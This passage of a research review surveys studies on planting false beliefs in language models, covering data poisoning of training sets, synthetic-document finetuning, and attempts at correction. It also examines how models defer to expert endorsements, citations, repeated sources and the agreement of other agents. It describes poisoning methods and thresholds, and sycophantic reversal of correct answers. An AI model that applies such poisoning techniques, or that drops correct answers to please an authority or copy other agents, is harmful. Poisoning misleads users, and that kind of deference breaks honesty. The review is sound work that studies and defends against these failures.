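That is about 0.13% of pages, compared with the 0.067% of documents that Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, an open training collection. The 0.13% is an upper limit because it assumes a planted comment on every page with a comment section and ignores the protections that many sites have. The researchers simulated the comments and posted nothing on real sites. Online adverts did not work as a way to plant text because their content doesn't appear in the text that crawlers extract. Some developers also have a model rewrite training documents before use,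 and about two-thirds of the planted claims survived this step. A campaign such as the pro-Russian Pravda network can bypass all these stages if a chatbot finds its pages through live search.

### False articles on a well-covered subject

Medicine is a harder case because correct text is abundant. Alber and colleagues tested it in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper. According to TechSpot, they used the Pile, a common training collection with over 14 million references to their three chosen medical topics. They replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on one topic with false articles written by GPT-3.5. The resulting models produced more misinformation on that topic and more harmful content on medical subjects the researchers had not targeted.

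The researchers then tried planting much less text. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that 2,000 false articles about vaccines, which made up one million of the 100 billion training tokens, led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. A review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, adds that the increase appeared in responses to adversarial prompts and that scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

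False articles can thus have a measurable effect when they are 0.001% of the tokens and far from a majority on their subject. But a slightly higher rate of harmful text is a much weaker effect than a changed default answer, and it doesn't show that 2,000 articles would make a model answer falsely when asked plainly whether vaccines work.

### How deeply a planted claim takes hold

A model could repeat a planted sentence without ever using it for anything else. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examined this possibility using synthetic document finetuning, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model. The study used 24 false facts. Some were plausible, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, and others were absurd, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each one, another model wrote 40,000 documents, including news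 articles and textbook passages, that took the fact for granted. The researchers then trained the target model on these documents together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The researchers measured what they call "belief depth" partly by checking whether models used a planted claim in related tasks. To test the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked models to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. The trained models generally relied on the planted claim in such tasks, unless the claim was absurd.

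Models also kept most planted claims when challenged. Telling a model that it had just been trained on something false, and that it should reason from first principles, only slightly reduced its use of the claim. Four turns of argument with a second model had little effect on most claims. Longer reasoning didn't help either. In tests, another model, Qwen3-32B, changed sides partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

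Claims that came only from the prompt were much weaker. Slocum and colleagues had a model write persuasive instructions for each false fact. Given these instructions, the unaltered Llama used the facts in ordinary tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model on documents that each followed a prompt stating the document's false fact. The model kept to facts supplied this way more reliably than to facts in a plain prompt, but still abandoned them when challenged over several turns. These facts were also weaker than those trained directly into a model with 10,000 documents each.

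Models usually began to state the planted claims after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. That is at least eight times the 250 documents that were enough for a backdoor, even though nearly all of the new text on each subject was false. One likely reason is that the claims contradicted what the model already knew. The probability that the original model gave the false answer predicted success fairly well, explaining around 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. Adding documents increased success most for absurd claims.

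Slocum and colleagues also come close to answering whether a model learns as much from many copies of one page as from many separate pages. They kept the number of training steps fixed and used fewer documents, repeating each one more often. This made little difference for the more plausible claims, but for one of the absurd claims, the false-answer rate on open questions fell from 80% to 50% when they used 2,000 documents instead of 40,000.

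Another comparison used 40,000 documents each time but varied how much they differed from one another. Training on paraphrases of a single text changed the answers to direct questions about as well as training on varied documents did. On the indirect tests, such as the bakery budget, varied documents worked much better. Apparently, repetition can change what a model states, but a claim needs to appear in many different settings before the model applies it widely.

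Slocum and colleagues' models learned a claim about equally well whether the documents cited well-known people and institutions, believable fictional ones, or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' models learned to rely more on definitions with a tag that had marked definitions consistent with other training text, whereas the names in Slocum and colleagues' documents had no such record within the new text.

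Warnings also had surprisingly little effect. The researchers added a notice to every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false, and one version listed the false details. These notices weakened the absurd claims but hardly affected the plausible ones. Documents no longer planted a claim effectively when they asked the model to pretend it was true.

### From a false answer to a wrong decision

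Tian and Rizoiu found a much weaker spread in their game with eight city cards. Although the models preferred the false capital in nearly every direct test, they chose its card only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on matching true statements. The difference from Slocum and colleagues' results may come partly from the training text, which repeated statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" in a few templates, much like the paraphrases that changed direct answers without spreading far. The game's error-correcting rule may explain more of the difference, since a task like writing oven code has no such rule.

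The false statements also caused mistakes with no obvious connection to them. In Gemma-2-9B, accuracy in the game fell by 26.4 points, while choices of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points. If some of a model's yes-or-no answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, the rule can select a third city.

A control group is important for judging whether false training text does wider damage to a model. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, a model trained on false capitals scored 4.39 points below its original version. A model trained on the true capitals lost 0.31 points less, a difference that could easily be chance, so nearly all of the loss came from the additional training itself.

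Tian and Rizoiu then tested real misinformation from Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, which claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people for fire-related matters and charged 24 over fires they allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers continued a model's training on a small text collection in which 100 passages from the posts made up 1.76% of the tokens. They then asked the model for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

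The model claimed that people had been arrested for arson in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Ten of the twelve prompts never mentioned arson, yet they produced 13 of the 15 claims. Only 7 of the 15 gave the number 183, so searching for that number would have missed more than half of them.

The model could learn the false number and the false story separately. To find out which part of the posts was responsible, the researchers wrote passages that paired each number (24 or 183) with each description (charges or arrests). Passages that described "arrests for arson" but gave the correct number, 24, led to false claims about arrests in 58.3% of answers. Passages that correctly described charges but gave the false number, 183, led to that number in 41.7% of answers and never to a claim about arrests.

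The posts also continued to affect decisions after the models had mostly stopped repeating the figure of 183. Tian and Rizoiu asked models trained on the original posts how many people had been charged, then checked whether each reply exceeded 50 and 100. As training went on, replies of exactly 183 fell from 22 of 48 to three, but wrong threshold results rose from 78 of 96 to 86 because the models gave other numbers that were also too high. At the end of neutral training, 68 of 96 results were wrong, so much of this error had nothing to do with the posts, but only 48 were wrong after training on the corrected versions.

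### Removing a planted claim by further training

More training on unrelated text doesn't reliably remove a planted claim. The preferences that Graf and colleagues planted shrank during instruction tuning, but Tian and Rizoiu saw the opposite in a Qwen model. After 2,048 further updates on text that left out the affected countries, the number of answers beginning with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

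Training on the true statements restored the correct answers, but sometimes badly impaired the models in other ways. In one experiment, where the false statements had originally replaced the true ones, the corrected models preferred the right capital in 96.4–100% of direct comparisons but won only 10.8% of the games, below the 12.5% expected from random guessing. Models that had never seen the false statements won 88.4% after identical training. The corrected models rarely picked the false capital, but their yes-or-no answers had become almost uninformative, even on questions whose answers didn't depend on which capital was right.

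The damage was much smaller when the false statements had originally appeared beside the true ones. In that case, correction restored the right capital in 98.8% of direct comparisons, and the models won 82.7% of the games, down from 88.8% before the correction.

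## Do academic wording, citations and expert endorsement make models accept false claims?

In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, models learned a planted claim about equally well whether the training documents cited famous institutions or no one. Signs of authority can have a much larger effect when a model reads them in its context, just before it answers. These signs take several forms, and a study that mixes them can't show which one changed the answer.

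An endorsement of the false date for the lighthouse at Orsby Head names someone who believes it, such as the professor of maritime history. The professor's opinion is some evidence if professors are usually right about their subject. A citation attaches a reference to the date, such as "(Harcourt, 2009)". The reference is evidence if the work exists and supports the date, which a model without search can rarely check. Scholarly wording changes only the prose, and anyone can imitate it, as in "archival records indicate first illumination in 1862".

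### When an expert endorses a wrong answer

Mammen and colleagues tested the effect of endorsement alone, using a single line that gave no reasons. They asked 11 models questions in algebra, law and medicine, and gave the endorser one of four ranks. For the medical questions, the ranks were first-year medical student, third-year student, chief resident and board-certified physician.

One of the models was an 8-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, which means it was trained to imitate that larger model. On MedQA, the physician's wrong endorsement lowered its accuracy by 35.6 points, compared with 9.3 for the chief resident, 3.3 for the third-year student and 1.9 for the first-year student. Most of the effect came from the step between resident and physician, although Mammen and colleagues describe the pattern as a gradient. The physician's wrong endorsements also concentrated the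 model's probability on fewer options, so it looked more confident while it was wrong more often.

The table gives the accuracy of this model and three others on MedQA.

| Model | No endorsement | First-year student endorses a wrong answer | Physician endorses a wrong answer | Physician endorses the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 54.3% | 52.4% | 18.7% | 92.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.3% | 64.7% | 39.8% | 89.6% |
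| Qwen-2.5-14B | 52.3% | 70.4% | 46.0% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.3% | 35.5% | 26.8% | 93.9% |

A model that copied the physician would score 100% when the physician was right and 0% when the physician was wrong. These four models scored close to 100% when the physician was right but well above 0% when the physician was wrong, so something other than the endorsement still influenced their choices.

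Comparing one endorsement with the plain question can be misleading. Qwen-2.5-14B scored 18 points higher when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer than on the plain question. It may have ruled out the answer because a beginner chose it, but its score also rose by 6 points when the student was right, so perhaps any extra line helped it answer in the expected format. The DeepSeek model lost 12.7 points when the student endorsed the right answer, an effect that Mammen and colleagues describe as near zero. Comparing endorsers of different ranks with each other is safer. In all four models, accuracy was 9 to 34 points lower when a physician endorsed a wrong answer than when a first-year student did.

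Mammen and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models remain susceptible to endorsements even though they can reason in writing, but their method doesn't really test this. They read each answer from the probabilities of the letters A to D, without generating any text, so the reasoning models apparently had no chance to reason. Two of them, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Olmo-3.1-32B-Think, scored only 25.7% and 27.7% on MedQA without an endorsement, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The experiment shows how an endorsement changes a model's immediate preference. A model that worked through the question first might recover, or it might find reasons to agree with the physician.

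The difference between ranks reappeared in a separate test. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) used the same four medical ranks on three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, including versions of Llama and Gemma from the table. The test covered only questions that the model had answered correctly without a hint, and all four endorsers suggested the same wrong answer. The physician's endorsement lowered accuracy the most in all three models.

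### When a specialist disagrees with the model

These were all fairly small models. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, included several recent commercial ones and examined whether changing an answer helped or hurt. They used 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and contracts, almost all with an excerpt containing the evidence needed to answer. After a model answered, they asked it to reconsider under three separate conditions. They mentioned no opposing view in the first, told the model that another assistant disagreed in the second, and added in the third that this assistant specialised in the subject. The disagreeing assistant gave only the opposite answer, without reasons.

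GPT-4o-mini abandoned 10.0% of its correct answers when the disagreement was anonymous and 16.9% when it came from the specialist. But a model that reconsiders can also correct mistakes, so Tang and Lin worked out when revision pays. Let a be the model's initial accuracy, h the fraction of its correct answers that it reverses, and b the fraction of its wrong answers that it reverses. With only two possible answers, every reversal turns right into wrong or wrong into right, so

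change in accuracy = (1 − a)b − ah

This is positive only if b/h is greater than a/(1 − a). Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, then reverses 5% of its correct answers and 10% of its wrong ones. It loses 45 correct answers and gains 10, even though it is twice as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. To break even, it would need to be nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one.

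None of the five models in the main test met this standard. Disagreement from a specialist lowered their accuracy by 1.9 to 16.1 points, although all five changed wrong answers more readily than right ones.

The specialist label caused only part of this loss. It made four of the five models reverse more often than anonymous disagreement did, but its effect on accuracy varied, so the number of reversals alone is a poor measure of the harm. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell a further 5.2 points. Claude Sonnet 4 reversed 2.6 points more often, and the increase came from the legal questions, but its accuracy showed no clear change. Gemini 2.0 Flash reversed less often when the other assistant was labeled a specialist, and its accuracy was 2.4 points higher.

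The other assistant always took the opposite side, so it was right only when the model was wrong. A model with 90% accuracy would therefore face a specialist who is wrong 90% of the time. Real specialists are presumably more reliable, but this one offered no evidence, while the model had the relevant text.

Tang and Lin also gave the anonymous and the specialist source an identical two-sentence argument, so that only the description of the source differed. The specialist label raised the reversal rate by 4.4 to 5.6 points in GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They repeated the comparison on four newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6-terra), using up to 250 questions for each, and found increases of 1.2 to 2.4 points. None of these was statistically significant on its own, but the pooled increase was 2.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval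 of 0.7 to 3.3.

The effect persists in recent models, but it amounts to about 20 extra changed answers in every 1,000. The prompts in this comparison didn't include the model's first answer as an earlier turn in the conversation, so the result shows how a label affects a decision. The effect could be different when the model has just given an answer in the same conversation.

Arguments seem to sway models more than expert labels do. In another set of prompts, adding a short argument to the specialist's disagreement raised reversals by 12.7 to 35.6 points across five models. Llama-3.3-70B reversed 43.4% of its answers and lost 28.4 points of accuracy. GPT-4o-mini wrote the arguments using only excerpts the models already had. The size of the effect is uncertain because the prompts also contained different amounts of filler text. Models also reversed more often when the prompt described the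 source as more reliable, which suggests that they treat an expert's title partly as information about reliability.

### When a claim comes with a citation

Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies*, tested how invented citations affect models' replies to false claims. They gave three models claims from FalseCite, a collection of 82,000 false claims, with no citation, a randomly chosen invented citation, or an invented citation that suited the subject. For the claim that the Backstreet Boys formed in 1998, a suitable citation might credit experts at PopCulture.com. They measured the share of replies that contained a hallucination, meaning false or invented material presented as fact.

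This share rose in every model. In GPT-4o-mini it went from 24.0% without a citation to 63.6% with a random one and 61.0% with a suitable one. In two smaller models, Falcon-7B and Mistral-7B, it rose by 8 to 19 points.

These figures depend on another model, GPT-4.1, which judged whether each reply was a hallucination. It was 75.2% accurate on an existing test of this skill and could not look up sources. Mao and colleagues told it to judge the claim itself when it couldn't verify a citation. But in their examples, GPT-4.1 accepted one reply with a plausible citation and rejected another with an implausible one. Random citations are more likely to look implausible, so GPT-4.1's judgments may account for some of the difference between random and suitable citations, and perhaps some of the overall rise.

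*From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of language models used as judges, lists a preference for authoritative-looking answers among the biases these judges tend to share. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) describes a test for this bias, which adds a fake citation to the worse of two answers and checks whether the judge changes its choice.

Recent models also have trouble telling an appeal to authority from an ordinary expert quotation. *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) asked six frontier models to find passages in 50 news articles that might exploit a reader's mental shortcuts, including passages that use credentials in place of evidence. The models marked passages of this kind in 30 articles on average, while the human-made reference labels listed 19. Most of the passages they marked looked like appeals to authority but were not. The test measures whether models recognise the cue,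 and a model could fail it without being easily swayed by experts.

FalseCite contained no true claims, so it couldn't show whether citations make models accept more claims or just make them less accurate. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) addressed this with AuthorityBench, a set of 220,564 prompts about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. It combines true and false claims with real and invented citations, and also includes each claim without a citation. Three of the seven models answered the full set, and the other four answered a balanced subset of 15,000 prompts. The table shows how adding an invented citation changed the results, in percentage points.

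| Model | Errors on true claims without a citation | Change in errors on true claims | Change in errors on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | +22.3 | −13.9 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 17.6% | +19.6 | Fell |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | +15.0 | −6.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | +10.2 | Rose |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.9% | +3.8 | Rose |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0% | +3.7 | Rose |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | +3.2 | No clear change |

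Errors on true claims rose in all seven models when the claims carried a citation. Simple deference to citations would have lowered these errors and raised errors on false claims, because the models would have accepted more claims of both kinds. In Llama, GPT 5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, errors on false claims fell, as we would expect if a citation made these models less likely to accept any claim, true or false.

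Given 100 true and 100 false claims, Llama would reject about 81 of the 200 without citations and about 118 with invented ones. This assumes that every error on a true claim is a rejection and every error on a false claim is an acceptance. General scepticism doesn't explain the results for the Gemma models or Phi-4 Mini, whose errors rose on both true and false claims, though by no more than 4.6 points on the false ones.

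Khurana and colleagues attribute the errors on true claims to "authority pressure", but that term hardly describes a model rejecting a true claim because its citation looks unreliable. Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models, so the problem isn't limited to invented sources.

Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable replies. Suppose a prompt cites Harcourt (2009), an article in a cardiology journal, for the claim that the lighthouse at Orsby Head opened in 1874. The date is right, but the article doesn't exist. A model might reply that it knows of no such article, or that the journal is an unlikely source for the date, without disputing the date.

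Khurana and colleagues don't say how they scored replies of this kind. Their judge, Qwen3-8B, was told whether the claim was true and had to give a yes-or-no verdict on whether the reply was a hallucination. It could easily have counted doubt about the source as denial of the fact. Two researchers also labelled 1,500 of the replies and agreed on 90.7% of them, which shows that people can apply the labels consistently, but they may both have counted doubt as denial. Without citations, Claude Haiku 4.5 was scored as wrong on 32.1% of true claims and only 17.0% of false ones, which is also puzzling. Perhaps cautious replies counted as errors there as well.

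The most extreme results were in general knowledge, which also had the weakest citations. When true claims had invented citations, error rates reached 77.9% for Llama and 77.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The claims in this category came from Wikipedia and had no academic references, so the researchers took "real" citations from papers in the other three subjects. As a result, no true claim in the category has a real citation that supports it. Half of the invented citations also came from the wrong field, which is a good reason for doubt.

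The results on legal claims offer some support for this explanation. DeepSeek's error rate on these claims was 7.0% when the citation was also legal and 35.7% when it came from another field. All seven models made more errors on legal claims with citations from other fields than with legal citations.

A journal's prestige made almost no difference. Khurana and colleagues grouped publications into four prestige levels, and average error rates differed by only 0.5 to 3.7 points between levels, in no consistent order. An invented paper in *Nature* had about the same effect as one in an obscure journal. The region suggested by the author's surname also had little effect.

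The form of the citation mattered more, with formats differing by 4 to 17 points. Opening the sentence with "According to" and the source was among the two worst formats in five of the seven models. Giving only a name and year was the least harmful in six. A prominent citation may simply lead the model to discuss the source.

This contrasts with the large gap between physicians and first-year students, possibly because those titles indicate how much a person knows about the question, while a journal's prestige is weak evidence of whether a particular claim is true. The type of source can still matter, since Schuster and colleagues found that models prefer institutional sources to individuals when two sources conflict.

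Findings conflict on whether citations make models more or less likely to accept false claims. Mao and colleagues measured a rise in acceptance of about 40 points in GPT-4o-mini, while Khurana and colleagues measured a fall in GPT 5.4 mini. The two studies took some of their claims from the same collections but used different models, prompts and judges. Newer models may be more likely to treat an unfamiliar reference as a reason for doubt, but neither experiment can establish that.

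### When a claim sounds scholarly

In an early study of style, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) asked models contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. Each question came with two passages from web pages, one supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and the model had to answer from these alone. A passage's win rate was the percentage of pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it, averaged over both orders of the two passages.

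The researchers then had Claude Instant edit the passages that supported "yes". Adding scientific references, using technical language or making the tone more objective either had no effect on the win rate or lowered it, compared with a control edit that added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Making a passage look relevant helped much more. Just stating at the top that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially.

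The result comes from an earlier generation of models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 Chat. Rewriting a passage in a scholarly tone can also remove useful details or make it harder to follow, which might cancel out any benefit from the tone. The questions were open to dispute, so a higher win rate did not mean the model had made an error. Wan and colleagues found little relation between a passage's win rate and how convincing the same model rated it, which also suggests that a model's stated opinion of a source is a poor guide to how much the source influences it.

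Results were very different for medical records. Omar and colleagues (2026), in *The Lancet Digital Health*, tested whether models would accept false medical statements in hospital discharge notes, Reddit posts and made-up patient cases. According to Science-Based Medicine, the models accepted false claims 32% of the time when the prompt was neutral. The figure was 46% for discharge notes and 9% for Reddit-style text. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of all the false statements, while some smaller models accepted more than half.

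Published accounts differ on the size of the study. Science-Based Medicine and Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) both report 20 models, and Science-Based Medicine reports more than 3.4 million prompts. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, an announcement from the institution behind the study, reports nine models and more than a million prompts.

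Clinical language may not explain the gap between 46% and 9%. Science-Based Medicine attributes the gap to wording, describing the material as the same false claims in different styles. However, *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes it as real discharge notes, health myths from social media, and 300 scenarios approved by clinicians. If the claims differed in this way, some could have been easier to recognise as false whatever their wording.

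The training data probably contains many examples of a popular health myth alongside corrections, but none for a wrong instruction given to one patient. A model may be unable to identify that error without a detailed understanding of the case. The researchers also placed a single false item in each case, so the false instruction in a discharge note sat among genuine medical details. The 37-point gap may matter for hospitals that use models to summarise records, but it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from style.

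Omar and colleagues also found that acceptance of false claims rose from 32% to 35% when a senior doctor endorsed them. Most of the other rhetorical tactics, including appeals to popularity, lowered acceptance. Science-Based Medicine calls the rise dramatic in one place and very slight in another, and the second description fits the numbers better. Even the three-point rise is uncertain, because the neutral example prompt includes an instruction to look for incorrect information, while the endorsed one includes a question about whether the statement is correct. The instruction to look for errors could itself make a model more sceptical.

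A proper test of wording would present the same false claim in clinical, academic and casual prose, keeping the details, length and surrounding text the same. Some indirect evidence suggests that style could matter. Mammen and colleagues found a pattern in models' internal activity that separated expert-sounding answers from simpler ones, and removing it also weakened the influence of expert titles.

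The evidence that expert endorsement influences models is therefore stronger than the evidence for citations or scholarly wording. The effect appears on questions with known answers, where no second model is needed to judge the replies, and in comparisons that change only the description of the source. However, the drops of 20 to 35 points come from small models that had to answer immediately. The best estimate for recent commercial models is closer to two extra changed answers per hundred.

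## Do models follow agreement between sources, or only repetition?

Several sources that agree can justify a much larger shift in a model's answer than one expert's endorsement can, provided they didn't all take the claim from the same place. A model that follows good evidence should therefore respond to the number of independent sources and ignore extra copies of the same source.

### What agreement is worth

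In the lighthouse example, the year is either 1862 or 1874, and each source is right 70% of the time. Such a source is 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33 times as likely to give 1862 if that is the true year as if it isn't. When three of them make their mistakes independently, these ratios multiply:

odds for 1862 = prior odds × (0.7/0.3)³ ≈ 1 × 12.7

Odds of 12.7 to 1 correspond to a probability of 12.7/13.7, or 92.7%. The prior odds are the odds before the model reads any sources, and a value of 1 means the two years were equally likely. If the second and third sources copied the first, they would repeat its date whether it was right or wrong. Each copy multiplies the odds by 1, so the probability stays at 70%.

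Adding a harbour record that gives 1874 and is right 90% of the time divides the odds for 1862 by 0.9/0.1 = 9.

| Sources in the context | Odds for 1862 | Probability of 1862 |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent sources | 12.7 | 92.7% |
| Three copies of one source | 2.33 | 70.0% |
| Three independent sources against the harbour record | 1.41 | 58.5% |
| Three copies of one source against the harbour record | 0.26 | 20.6% |

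With the harbour record in the context, the more probable year depends on where the other three pages got their date, which a reader seldom knows for certain. Let c be the chance that the second and third pages copied the first. All three then give 1862 with probability 0.7c + 0.343(1 − c) if it is the true year, and 0.3c + 0.027(1 − c) if it isn't. Without the harbour record, a 10% chance of copying lowers the probability of 1862 from 92.7% to 87.5%, and a 50% chance lowers it to 76.1%. With the harbour record, 1862 remains the more probable year only if the chance of copying is below about 5%.

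Agreement is stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. If the lighthouse could equally well have opened in any of eleven years, and a mistaken source was equally likely to give any of the ten wrong ones, three independent sources would seldom make the same mistake. Their agreement would then justify more than 99.9% confidence, while three copies of one source would still justify only 70%.

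Equal prior odds are rare in practice. If a model has learned in training that 1874 is nine times as likely as 1862, three independent sources for 1862 should raise its confidence in that date to only 58.5%, the same as when they contradict the harbour record. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) raises a related objection to systems that always trust the context, or always trust the model's own knowledge, when the two conflict. Such a fixed rule ignores the prior. The paper proves that the rule's score changes along a straight line as the share of correct contexts rises, and that the best achievable score follows a curve above every such line.

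### Siding with the larger number of passages

Researchers noticed early that models tend to choose the answer with more passages supporting it. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked eight models questions without any documents, and kept each model's answer and the background information it wrote to support that answer. They then had ChatGPT write coherent passages supporting a rival answer. They put passages for both answers in the context and recorded how often the model kept its original answer, excluding replies of "uncertain". The table shows results on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works.

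| Model | 0 for, 2 against | 1 for, 2 against | 1 for, 1 against | 2 for, 2 against | 2 for, 1 against | 2 for, 0 against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 30.0% | 43.0% | 63.3% | 86.2% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 75.4% | 91.0% | 99.8% |
| PaLM 2 | 15.8% | 15.8% | 56.8% | 53.9% | 69.9% | 89.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.0% | 21.6% | 58.4% | 62.9% | 72.9% | 96.0% |

Xie and colleagues concluded that models "follow the herd", and the proportion of passages on each side clearly matters, but it doesn't explain everything. ChatGPT kept its answer more often with two passages on each side than with one, although equal additions to both sides cancel out in the odds calculation. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, a preference for evidence that agrees with the model's initial answer. The larger sets also included human-written text, such as Wikipedia passages,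 so the two conditions differ in the kind of text as well as the number of passages.

Some models hardly responded to the proportion of passages supporting their answer on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that require several facts. Vicuna-7B kept its answer 86.1% of the time when a third of the passages supported it and 89.8% when two-thirds did.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) called the same tendency "majority rule" in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*. They gave Llama 2 7B sets of 5, 10 or 20 passages and varied the ratio of truthful to misleading ones. The model's answers tended to follow whichever kind was more common. In a separate test with equal numbers of each, five of eight models gave answers that overlapped more with the misleading passages than with the truthful ones. ChatGPT wrote the misleading passages, which may have stated the false answer more directly than the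 retrieved truthful passages stated the true one.

Neither experiment varied who the passages came from. Each additional passage added both another apparent source and another statement of the answer, so a model that followed the majority of sources would have produced the same results as one that followed repetition.

### Separating sources from repeated text

Schuster and colleagues used their test on conflicting tables to separate agreement between sources from repetition. They built 7,440 pairs of tables from 373 fictional entities. To create the conflicts, they changed most numbers by up to 20% and took other values from lists or a language model's suggestions. One of the researchers then checked every alternative and removed the highly implausible ones. They tested 13 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters from four open families (Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3).

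The sources were fictional too, so no model could have learned anything about their record. They were newspapers and government agencies in invented places, people with common American names, and social-media users with names such as @GrantedMortal7505. To compare two types of source, the researchers averaged the shift in probability over all the pairs. A 12-point preference for government agencies over social-media users means that naming an agency above one table and a user above the other raises the probability of the agency table's answer by an average of 12 percentage points.

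All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one without. Overall, government sources ranked first, newspapers second, and individuals and social-media users last. Eleven models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Every model was also consistent, so one that preferred government to newspapers and newspapers to individuals also preferred government to individuals.

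Among sources of the same type, all the models shifted toward newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Academic titles had only a weak effect, unlike the medical titles in Mammen and colleagues' experiments. A title may matter less when it has no obvious connection to the question, such as one about the budget of a fictional event.

The researchers then tested whether agreement could overturn the ranking. They set social-media sources against a single government source in three ways:

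- Two different users each had their own copy of the same table.
- The same two users' names appeared together above one table.
- One user's table appeared twice, under the same name both times.

The next table gives the average change in preference compared with one user's table against the government's, in percentage points.

| | Social-media table appears once | Social-media table appears twice |
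|---|---|---|
| One user | Baseline | 30.0 |
| Two users | 6.2 | 33.9 |

Repetition accounts for most of what looks like majority following in this test. With two users, the models shifted by 33.9 points when the table appeared twice but only 6.2 when it appeared once, although the number of sources was the same. Repeating one user's table shifted them by 30.0 points, so attributing the second copy to another user added only about four points.

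Both kinds of repetition reversed the original ranking, and all 13 models came to prefer the social-media answer. When two names shared one table, the models kept their preference for government. The reversal sometimes overcame only a small preference. In Gemma 3 4B, government originally led social media by 3.4 points, and repetition shifted the preference by 33.2 points.

The 6.2-point shift could be reasonable. Suppose social-media users are right 60% of the time and government agencies 80%. If one user disagrees with one agency, the user's answer should have a probability of about 27%, and a second independent user who agrees with the first would raise it to 36%. A second copy of the first user's table should leave it at 27%, so the whole 30-point shift is repetition bias.

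Two users with identical tables are a less clear case, because people who write separately rarely produce the same text word for word. A reader should suspect copying and become only slightly more confident in the claim. Copying is also common in news, where dozens of papers can print one agency's report under their own names. A model that treated each printing as additional support would be counting copies as independent evidence, which is the mistake shown in the odds calculation.

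Repetition also influenced models when the repeated table had no named source. Most models preferred such a table to one that appeared once with a source, although they normally prefer sourced tables to unsourced ones. The effect of repetition was stronger when neither table had a source, so source labels do reduce it somewhat.

These tests don't show which feature of the repeated text moves the answer. A second copy states the value again, but it also takes up more of the context and puts the same answer in two of the three positions. The researchers averaged over all the orders, which removes the effect of a preference for any one position but not the effect of the extra text. They also measured the size of the change without its direction, so the 6.2-point average may include models that moved toward the government source. None of the three tests covers the ordinary case of independent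 reporting, in which two sources give the same value in their own words.

The models also had to answer in an artificial way, by choosing between two options without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers read each choice from the probabilities of the answer tokens. A model that first wrote out its reasoning might detect that two tables were identical and came from the same user. Using tables prevented writing style from affecting the comparison, but few web pages consist of tables. The two values were also equally plausible, and repeating an absurd claim might influence models less.

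In a separate check of the basic source preferences, Schuster and colleagues added a third option, "Can't be answered", which is the sensible reply when two equally plausible tables disagree and neither has a source. Eight of the 13 models gave this option a probability below 10%, although Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59.4%. Eleven models still ranked the sources the same way, so the ranking doesn't depend on forcing a choice.

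### When other models agree

Language models also read one another's answers when several work on a problem together. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people answered after a group had agreed on a wrong answer. The researchers tested 11 models on 3,299 multiple-choice questions about logic and language. Each model answered alone, then again after reading answers that the researchers had set in advance for six other agents.

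Their conformity rate measures how many correct answers a model loses:

conformity rate = questions right alone but wrong with the group / questions right alone

In the simplest test, all six agents gave the same wrong answer. In two others, the model first read earlier rounds of discussion. In one of these, the agents answered the earlier rounds correctly and then gave wrong answers. The other test reversed this order. Nobody told the model which of the earlier answers were correct.

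| Model | Group wrong, no earlier rounds | Group right earlier, wrong now | Group wrong earlier, right now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
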